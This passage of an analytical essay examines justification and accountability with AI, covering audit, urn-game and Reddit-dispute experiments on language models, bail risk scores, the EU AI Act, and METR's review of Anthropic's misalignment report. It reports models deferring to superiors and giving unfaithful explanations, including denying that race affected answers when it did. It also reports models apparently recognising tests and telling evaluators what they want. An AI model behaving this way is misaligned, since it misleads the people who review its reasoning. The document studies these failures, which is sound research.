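These models had instructions to judge the dispute and pick a label. When the researchers removed the instructions and sent only the story, the share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38% to 9%, and 21% gave no verdict. Perhaps the models judged the narrator more harshly when writing for somebody who wanted a verdict than when writing to the narrator. But removing the instructions also removed the labels, and another model had to sort the free-form replies into categories, so the change of audience might explain only part of the difference.

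### Who can change an auditor's estimate

The students who had already rated the policies defended their ratings instead of moving toward a partner's known views. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) studied something similar in models that had already given an answer. Each model played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated how much a manufacturer should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills. In one case the company had set aside $850,000, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million.

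After giving its estimate, the model received a message saying that someone considered the estimate too high or too low and had no further information to offer. This person was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow associate, a reviewer from another firm, or the client's chief financial officer. Wang ran 9,050 follow-up trials across 12 settings, each a model at one level of reasoning.

The table shows the average change for six of these settings, first in response to "too high" and then in response to "too low". The scale spans the gap between the company's figure and the audit team's, so in the example a change of +30 would add about $330,000.

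| Model | Partner | Fellow associate | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 / +8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, low effort | 0 / +14 | 0 / +11 | 0 / +12 | 0 / +3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 / +10 | −4 / +5 | −1 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 / +30 | −1 / 0 | −2 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 / +30 | −14 / +13 | −20 / +17 | −12 / +4 |
| Gemma 4, with reasoning | −59 / +77 | −18 / +50 | −57 / +59 | +3 / +71 |

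Compared with a neutral request to confirm the estimate, the partner's challenge had a statistically reliable effect in nine of the 12 settings. The fellow associate's and the outside reviewer's challenges each had a reliable effect in seven settings. After a correction for the number of tests, the counts fall to eight for the partner, three for the associate and six for the reviewer. When the CFO called the estimate too high, Haiku lowered it in about a third of trials, while the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never did.

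Models therefore don't simply agree with whoever speaks last. The outside reviewer moved estimates about as much as a colleague did, so Wang suggests that models distinguish people with a stake in the figure from people without one. This fits the idea that models treat opinions as evidence, because disagreement from an auditor with no stake is some sign of a mistake.

A CFO who says that the reserve should be even larger is arguing against the company's apparent interest, which ought to make the claim more credible. Gemma raised its estimate every time a CFO said this, but Opus and Sonnet never did. Those two models seem to have disregarded the CFO's opinion whether or not it served that interest.

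In half of the settings, the partner also moved estimates reliably further than the fellow associate did. That could be deference to a boss, or a reasonable assumption that partners know more. To separate these explanations, the experiment would have needed a condition in which the partner never sees the revised figure, like the private-grader condition in the test of factual questions.

Many of these models backed down from answers they had committed to, whereas people tended to bolster theirs. The comparison is loose because nobody told the students in 1989 that their ratings were wrong, and the models' only commitment was a copy of their first answer in the prompt. The GPT-6 models and Opus changed their answers almost only toward the larger, more cautious figure, while Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma moved in both directions.

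Wang then added a hint of a career reward. Either the partner mentioned that promotions were coming up and that the associate was the front runner, or the CFO mentioned that the company would soon be hiring and admired the associate's work. The models moved an average of 5.8 points less toward the challenger's position after these hints than after a neutral remark of similar length. They also referred the matter to a superior more often (by 41 percentage points) and more often described the situation as a threat to independence or used similar language (by 59 points).

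Part of the drop in movement may come from the praise in both hints. An early version of the partner's neutral remark said the working papers were in good order, and this alone made the models give way less. Compared with that remark, the inducement reliably reduced movement in only four settings.

These results don't show which models judged best, because the cases had no correct figure. A model that doesn't change its answer could be right or just inflexible.

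### Announcing a score

In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of announcing an evaluation. Their models played a game with two urns, one with mostly red chips and one with mostly blue. The model had to work out which urn the chips were coming from, based partly on reports from another participant about the color of a chip the model couldn't see. These reports were true 80% of the time, but the model didn't know this and had to estimate the participant's reliability.

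If 80% of the chips in the red urn are red and 80% of those in the blue urn are blue, this participant has a 68% chance of reporting red if the urn is red and a 32% chance if it is blue. A report of red should therefore roughly double the odds that the urn is red. If a model puts the participant's reliability at 0.5, the report is equally likely with either urn and doesn't change the model's odds.

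The researchers varied how they described the participant. In the most uneven case, GPT-5.6 Luna answered exactly 0.5 for 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. Its other answers indicated slightly more trust in participants described as Black (0.85 against 0.81), so an audit of those answers alone would have missed the difference in how often it answered 0.5.

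In a repeated version of the game, some models learned that each estimate would be scored as 1 minus half the Brier score used in the forecasting tournament, so higher scores were better. When reports are true 80% of the time, an estimate of 0.8 scores 0.84 on average, while an estimate of 0.5 always scores 0.75.

Announcing the score without revealing whether a report was true mostly led models to discard more reports. At low reasoning effort, Luna answered 0.5 in 31% of the earlier single-round games. With a score announced, it did so in 97% to 100% of first rounds, depending on the description, and kept that answer for all 12 rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 0.5 in 73% to 97% of first rounds, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 60% to 87%. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved, answering 0.5 only 10% to 27% of the time with a score, compared with 50% to 90% without one. Claude Opus 5 didn't change.

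An answer of 0.5 resembles the noncommittal middle position that people can take to avoid an audience's criticism, since it can never earn a terrible score. But it is a reasonable guess for someone who has no idea whether a stranger is honest, and it lowered the models' scores only because these strangers were mostly honest. It also nearly eliminated Luna's unequal treatment of Black and white participants, though only because Luna now ignored almost everybody.

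Other models received the score and, after every round, feedback on whether the report had been true. Luna still started with low trust in everyone, but its average estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76 over the 12 rounds. Sonnet and Terra changed similarly, while Opus started with too much trust and its estimates fell. By the last rounds, the gap between Black and white participants was below 0.02 in at least four of the five models.

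The improvement was in equal treatment and in the later rounds. Luna's average score over the whole game was 0.808 with feedback, about the same as the 0.81 that Arnold and colleagues report for the version with no score, because the early distrust offset the later gains. Unlike the forecasting tournament, this experiment can separate the effect of feedback from that of the scoring rule. Both scored versions used the same rule, so the feedback must explain the difference between them.

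The experiment is less informative about the effect of having to give reasons, because the models explained their estimates in every version, scored or not. They also knew that the evaluator wanted accurate probabilities, so the experiment tests outcome accountability with a known standard. The wording also mattered a lot. In a pilot, a sentence warning that hedging toward 0.5 loses points moved one estimate from 0.5 to 1.0, so the researchers dropped it.

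### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Someone who defends a decision may sincerely give reasons that had little to do with it. Researchers who study language models call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A common test is to change one detail and see whether the answer changes. If it does and the explanation never mentions the detail, the explanation has left out a cause. For example, the manager could give the model Tom's file with a woman's name on it. If the model stops recommending the candidate and cites a lack of experience, she has good reason to doubt the explanation.

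The urn game works as a test of this kind because only the participant's description varied. In one comparison, a model discarded a Black schoolboy's reports in 77% of sessions and a white schoolboy's in 17%, so at least 60 of the 77 percentage points depended on the description. The model's explanations included statements such as "the participant's race and age are not used in the assessment." If it had said this every time it discarded the Black schoolboy's reports, the statement would have been false in more than three-quarters of those sessions.

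In the audit experiment, the challenge was the only thing that changed between the first and second estimates, and a neutral request to confirm barely moved the estimate in 10 of the 12 settings. Yet in most explanations of a revised estimate, the model didn't mention the challenger. It typically derived the new figure from the case file, as if it had just reread the file.

Sonnet lowered its estimate by an average of 20 points when the partner called it too high and raised it by 30 when the partner called it too low. A challenge could prompt an honest second look at the file, but it's hard to believe that happened here, because the same file can't fully explain changes in both directions. A supervisor who reads only the final explanation would mistake deference for independent reasoning.

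Arnold and colleagues found that models gave much the same justification, that they had no track record for the participant, for estimates anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0. This is another sign that a model's explanation may not match its answer, but it is weaker evidence. Two people can agree that a stranger has no track record and still disagree about how far to trust strangers. The stated reason is then incomplete, but not necessarily false.

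Longer reasoning may not solve the problem. Wang cites a 2026 study by Feng and colleagues in which writing out their reasoning made models' final decisions less sycophantic but could also hide the remaining sycophancy behind flawed arguments.

These tests can reveal that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing them doesn't prove that it is faithful, since a model might mention the detail that mattered and misdescribe its role. Researchers can also test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. None of the three 2026 experiments shows that models bolster in the way people do. To show that, researchers would have to find that committing to an answer makes a model's reasoning more one-sided.

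### Reasons before the answer and after it

A language model writes from beginning to end, so its explanation can influence its verdict only if the explanation comes first, although some models reason privately before they write anything the user sees.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared the two orders on 100 of the Reddit disputes. The table shows how often each model's verdict changed when the model had to explain first, when the same instructions moved to a different part of the prompt, and when the model judged the same dispute again.

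| Model | Explanation first | Instructions moved | Same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 10% |
| Average | 23% | 23% | 8% |

In the larger sample that included reworded disputes, models blamed both sides or nobody in 20.5% of cases when they explained first, compared with 15.2% when they gave the verdict first. This resembles the finding that people who wrote down their thoughts before taking a stand considered more sides of an issue. The result alone doesn't show that models should always explain first.

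Part of the effect of explaining first may be general instability, because moving the instructions changed just as many verdicts (middle column) without giving the models any extra chance to think. The last column probably understates this instability, because it comes from the full set of disputes, whereas the sample of 100 contained a larger share of ambiguous ones. The study also can't show which order gave better verdicts, or whether either produced faithful explanations.

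Newer models that write out long reasoning before answering weren't much steadier. Their verdicts changed across prompt formats in 19% of cases. They explicitly checked their conclusions in almost half of their reasoning, but mostly on disputes where models disagreed with each other anyway, so it's unclear whether the checking helped.

### When a model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes that it is being evaluated may be able to work out what the evaluator is looking for. The evaluator's views are then no longer unknown, and the model can give the answer the evaluator considers right.

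The CFO's hint about a job may be an example. Wang's prompt didn't mention independence, but auditors' ethical code treats employment with a client as a threat to it, and a model trained on that code has probably seen many similar exercises. Nearly every explanation from several of the commercial models called the hint such a threat. The models might do the same in a real audit, or they may have recognized an exam question and given the answer they thought the examiner wanted. Wang didn't test for this.

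A model doesn't need much information to adapt its answers to their intended use. Cao, Jiang and Xu, in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, studied measures that shouldn't depend on how they will be used. If the manager asks a model to rate how confident the candidates sound in their emails, for example, the ratings should be the same whether or not she plans to predict sales with them. They found that disclosing the purpose shifted the measures toward it, and that accidental hints earlier in a conversation could have the same effect. The shifted measures looked better on data from before the model's knowledge cutoff, but had no advantage on later data.

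That study concerns stated purposes, not tests that a model recognizes on its own. But if a stray hint can shift a measurement, withholding the evaluator's opinion probably isn't enough to make the evaluator unknown to the model. The test's purpose and the signs that it is a test would also have to be hard to detect. This is also a problem for developers who report test results to outside reviewers.

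### The missing test of an unknown audience

A brief search found no experiment that directly tested whether an evaluator with unknown views makes a model reason more even-handedly about values. *Follow the Norm* (2026), a paper on how training and prompts affect the reasons models give, cites Lerner and Tetlock's review of accountability and is a good place to look for a related test.

Researchers could fairly easily adapt the 1989 experiment by replacing the students with models and keeping the same audiences, orders and scoring. As in the test with the private grader, they would need to check that the model had correctly identified its audience.

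The results would be harder to interpret than the students' for three reasons. Developers often train models to present several sides of a political controversy, so the notes might be equally complex in every condition. A thousand runs of one model are more like one student answering a thousand times than like a thousand students, so the experiment would need many different models. Finally, a model told nothing about its evaluator may write to suit the people who rated its replies in training. The researchers could check for this by adding a condition that describes a typical rater. If the model writes the same notes for that rater as for the stranger, the stranger condition probably didn't test the effect of an unknown audience.

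## Rules and practices that require reasons for decisions involving AI

An experimenter chooses the audience, announces it at a set moment and decides what people must explain. A law or company policy settles the same things, often without anyone having thought about them. Four questions help to predict how a real justification requirement will affect decisions:

- Does the decision-maker know about the duty before she sees the evidence?
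- Can she guess what the reviewer thinks?
- Must she give reasons for every decision, or only for departing from the AI's advice?
- Does the reviewer judge how she decided, or how the decision turned out?

### Reasons for departing from a risk score

Kentucky judges usually set bail by phone. A court officer describes the defendant and the alleged offense, and within a few minutes the judge decides whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. In 2011 the officer could also report a low, moderate or high risk that the defendant would miss court or be rearrested. The risk level came from a simple checklist, mostly about criminal history.

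In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, but Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports that a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

Judges therefore knew about the duty before they heard any facts, knew which answer the legislature preferred, and had to give a reason only if they disagreed with it. It isn't clear that anyone assessed the reasons, but the public could notice an outcome, such as the violent rearrest of somebody the judge had released.

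Albright studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. The recommendation applied to 90% of cases, although judges had previously granted release without money in only 32%. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the law raised the share released without money by 15 percentage points from a starting level of 31%. This is a large effect, but it implies that judges still rejected the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which summarizes Stevenson and Doleac's (2018) findings on Kentucky and Virginia, also reports that many judges ignored the recommendations.

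Albright then compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, those just below the line were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, because they had a milder label and fewer of them had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 13.7 points. The 7.6-point increase is the estimated effect of the recommendation, almost half of the 16% rate among defendants just above the line.

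These estimates have some weaknesses. The usable data begin less than three months before the law took effect. The law also made judges consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. Albright estimates that judges had already consulted it in about 81% of cases, and adjusting for this lowers the effect from 7.6 points to 6.2.

A bigger problem for studying accountability is that the recommendation and the duty to explain departures took effect together. Judges may have followed the recommendation more often to avoid giving a reason, to protect themselves from blame, or because they accepted the legislature's view of how much risk was tolerable, and the study's design doesn't distinguish among these explanations.

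Albright favors protection from blame, and sets out a simple model of it. A judge who cares only about her reputation requires money if:

chance of misconduct after release × blame for it > chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail × cost to her of jailing him

Suppose the chances are 15% and 50%, the blame is 10 and the cost of jailing is 2. The left side is 1.5 (0.15 × 10) and the right side is 1 (0.5 × 2), so she requires money. If she can say that she followed the state's recommendation, the blame might fall to 6, which lowers the left side to 0.9. She then releases him, although her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

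Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score. This was mostly because judges in places with more Black defendants responded less to it, which agrees with Stevenson's earlier study of the same reform. Albright suggests that the recommendation offered these judges less political cover. If so, judges responded differently to the same rule because they expected different audiences.

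Kentucky also had a stricter duty, though it didn't depend on a risk score. A 2011 statute required a written order explaining any refusal to release people facing certain drug charges (Justia, 2011). A later bill in the Kentucky Legislature called for reasons "specific to the defendant", perhaps to prevent stock phrases.

### Why explaining only departures favors the tool's answer

If a judge must explain her decision only when she disagrees with an AI tool, she knows that nobody will question her for agreeing with it. The tool then works like an audience with known views, even if she can't guess the reviewer's opinion of a particular defendant.

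A rule that requires judges to explain only their departures from a tool's advice also hides the mistakes it encourages. Suppose a tool gives bad advice in 12 cases out of 100, and a judge follows it in 90 cases, including nine of the bad ones. A reviewer who reads only her ten explanations for departing from the advice will never see those nine mistakes. The reviewer may also conclude that the judge errs mainly when she disagrees with the tool, since those are the only errors the reviewer can see.

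Following the recommendation wasn't necessarily bad in Kentucky. Judges already faced a known audience, a public that notices when a released defendant commits a crime but rarely notices when someone is jailed needlessly. A recommendation to release people gave judges a way to justify release to that public. Albright mentions New York judges who said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, similarly treats risk scores as something judges use to manage their legitimacy.

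The effect would be more worrying if the tool recommended detention, because judges already risk blame for releasing a defendant and would then also have to explain the release. Whether a rule that requires reasons only for departures from the recommendation improves decisions therefore depends on whether the recommendation counteracts the pressure judges are already under or adds to it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

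The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, hiring and criminal justice. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

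An overseer can be aware of automation bias without being accountable, because she may not expect anyone to ask why she agreed with the system. In Skitka's flight simulator study, explaining the bias to participants reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act makes the wrong party, or at least only one of the right ones, responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias. That duty falls only on the provider, but the bias depends partly on the overseer's motivation and on how her organization works, which the provider doesn't control. The deployer, the organization that uses the system, must choose competent overseers. It also decides who will question an overseer and when, so the Act leaves most of the conditions that matter for accountability up to the deployer.

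Enforcement will also be difficult, because to prove that somebody relied too heavily on a system, a regulator may need to know what the right decision was, and often nobody knows. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on automation bias, and they question whether the law should regulate the bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it.

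Article 86 is closer to a justification requirement. When a decision based on a high-risk system's output seriously affects someone who thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer knows about this duty in advance, but has to explain a particular decision only after making it. By then it has a position to defend, and it usually knows that the person asking disagrees. Research on commitment suggests that the deployer will mostly give reasons why the decision was right.

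The right could still encourage balanced thought in a choice between two people. Whether the manager promotes Tom or Priya, the other may ask for an explanation, so she doesn't know before deciding which of them she will have to answer. But when an official decides whether to grant a benefit to a single applicant, only a refusal is likely to bring a request for an explanation. Granting every doubtful claim would let the official avoid explaining, just as following the recommendation does in Kentucky.

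The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The timetable may have changed since then.

### When the system writes the officer's reasons

A police officer can cite a risk score to support a decision, and a general-purpose AI system built on a language model can also write the argument for her. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that this undermines safeguards that police forces developed for narrower tools.

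A narrow tool does one task, such as estimating the chance that someone will reoffend. Its developers can measure how often it is wrong, and for whom. Its output is also limited enough that the tool's contribution can be distinguished from the officer's judgment. A general-purpose system can summarize a witness statement, assess a report that a child may be in danger, or write an intelligence analysis, and each new use takes little more than writing a prompt. There is no settled standard for checking such texts. A summary can mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

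Relins and Birks conclude that when police use general-purpose AI, "the appearance of explanation" replaces explanation, and accountability erodes because the systems produce text optimized to persuade. They recommend that police pause operational use of these systems until there is adequate evidence about their safety. Their paper makes an argument without an experiment, so it doesn't show how often officers accept a persuasive but wrong assessment.

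Their argument raises a problem for the theory of accountability. An unknown audience is supposed to make people think because they have no easy way to satisfy it. But an officer with a language model can ask it to defend her decision and answer the likely objections from both sides, then submit the result under her own name. The text might score 5 for integrative complexity even if she had barely considered the case. Her reviewer would learn little about her thinking or, if the model's explanation is unfaithful, about how the model produced its answer.

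The same system could instead help her, for example if she asked it for the strongest objection to her provisional view before deciding. A supervisor could also question her in person without the text in front of her. The Dutch study of legal professionals gives this some indirect support, because participants who expected to explain themselves face to face remembered the evidence better. But they could not use a machine to prepare their answers.

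### A developer that answers to outside reviewers

AI companies also justify their own decisions, including decisions to use or release models that might be dangerous. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

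Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came after the main decisions it defends. It covers Anthropic's models as of July 15, 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) appeared on August 14. Anthropic had launched one of the main models, Mythos 5, in June, and already had the other, Model 2, for internal use. The report also describes a separate review process before internal deployment, so some of the reasoning may have come earlier. But neither the published report nor METR's review in October could have affected the original decisions.

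Anthropic could nevertheless expect outside scrutiny when it made these decisions. METR had already published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and reviewed two more of the company's risk assessments in the spring of 2026. Anthropic was therefore in much the same position as the students in 1989 who rated the policies before writing down their thoughts. Expecting scrutiny may have made the company decide more carefully, but a report written after a decision is still likely to emphasize the reasons in favor of it.

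Anthropic could also guess much about METR's views, because METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion. A known critic can be useful, as the conservative partner was for liberal students. The August report includes a section on limitations, such as the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes. It also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, whose views Anthropic largely knows.

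METR judged Anthropic's argument separately from its conclusion. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they still called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A reviewer who looked only at outcomes might have stopped after noting that nothing terrible had happened.

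Jurkovic and colleagues had their own reasons to please Anthropic, since they relied entirely on its internal version of the report and it could veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Their criticism suggests they didn't simply conform, but a veto can make reviewers more cautious even if nobody uses it.

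METR had much more access for two publications in November, but readers had less chance to check its work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted evidence.

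The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. That view came in November, almost four months after the date the report covered, when it could only affect later decisions. Before deployment, it could have given Anthropic a reason to reconsider.

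### A redesigned bail call

Kentucky's phone call is short and follows a fixed order, which makes it a convenient procedure to redesign. A new version could work like this:

1. The judge knows before each call that another judge may review the case. Nobody chooses the reviewer until after the decision.
2. The officer describes the case without giving the risk level or recommendation. The judge notes the best reason for release, the best reason against it, and a rough estimate of the risk.
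3. The officer gives the risk level and the recommendation.
4. The judge decides and gives a reason specific to the defendant, whether or not she follows the recommendation.
5. For a random sample of cases, a computer picks a reviewer from a panel of judges in other counties. The reviewer knows who made the decision but not whether the defendant was later rearrested.

Recording an estimate first gives the judge something to compare with the recommendation. The judge gives considerations on both sides before the estimate, and isn't asked to decide until later, so that the estimate doesn't become a position to defend. The reviewer should treat a change of mind as normal.

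When decision-makers must give reasons for agreeing with an AI tool, they can't justify a decision just by saying they followed it. The requirement also lets reviewers compare decisions that followed the tool with those that departed from it, which they need to do to notice selective use.

Drawing the reviewer at random helps only if the panel's members disagree. If nine of the ten are known to favor money bail, the judge can guess what will please her reviewer nine times out of ten. An evenly split panel would make her guess no better than chance. She might still learn which phrases every reviewer likes, so reviewers should vary their questions from case to case.

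The evidence for the parts varies:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Notice before the evidence | Tested in laboratories, where it reduced several errors |
| Reviewer with unknown views | Tested on political opinions, where it increased complexity; effect on bail errors extrapolated |
| Estimate before advice | Used in experiments on advice, but without the comparison needed here; benefit extrapolated |
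| Reasons for agreement as well as departures | Extrapolated |
| Reviewer drawn at random | Extrapolated from experiments on unknown audiences |
| Reviewer doesn't know the outcome | Extrapolated from mixed results on process accountability |

The whole procedure seems to be untested. A state could test it by randomly assigning some counties to the new call and others to a call in which judges explain only departures. Both groups would need the same recommendations and the same amount of review, since otherwise a difference might arise because reviewers read more cases in one group.

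The workload looks manageable. Albright's data include about 4,800 cases a month, so reviewing 2% would take about 95 reviews a month across the state. A judge with 50 calls a month would average one review, which may be too few to affect how she handles the other 49. Asking for reasons in every case would lengthen calls that now take minutes, and a busy judge might start using stock phrases for agreement as well.

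The redesign could also put more people in jail. If Kentucky's judges released more defendants because following the recommendation protected them from blame, requiring them to explain why they agree would remove some of that protection. A legislature that mainly wants fewer people in jail might reasonably prefer the old rule, even though it encourages judges to agree without thinking.
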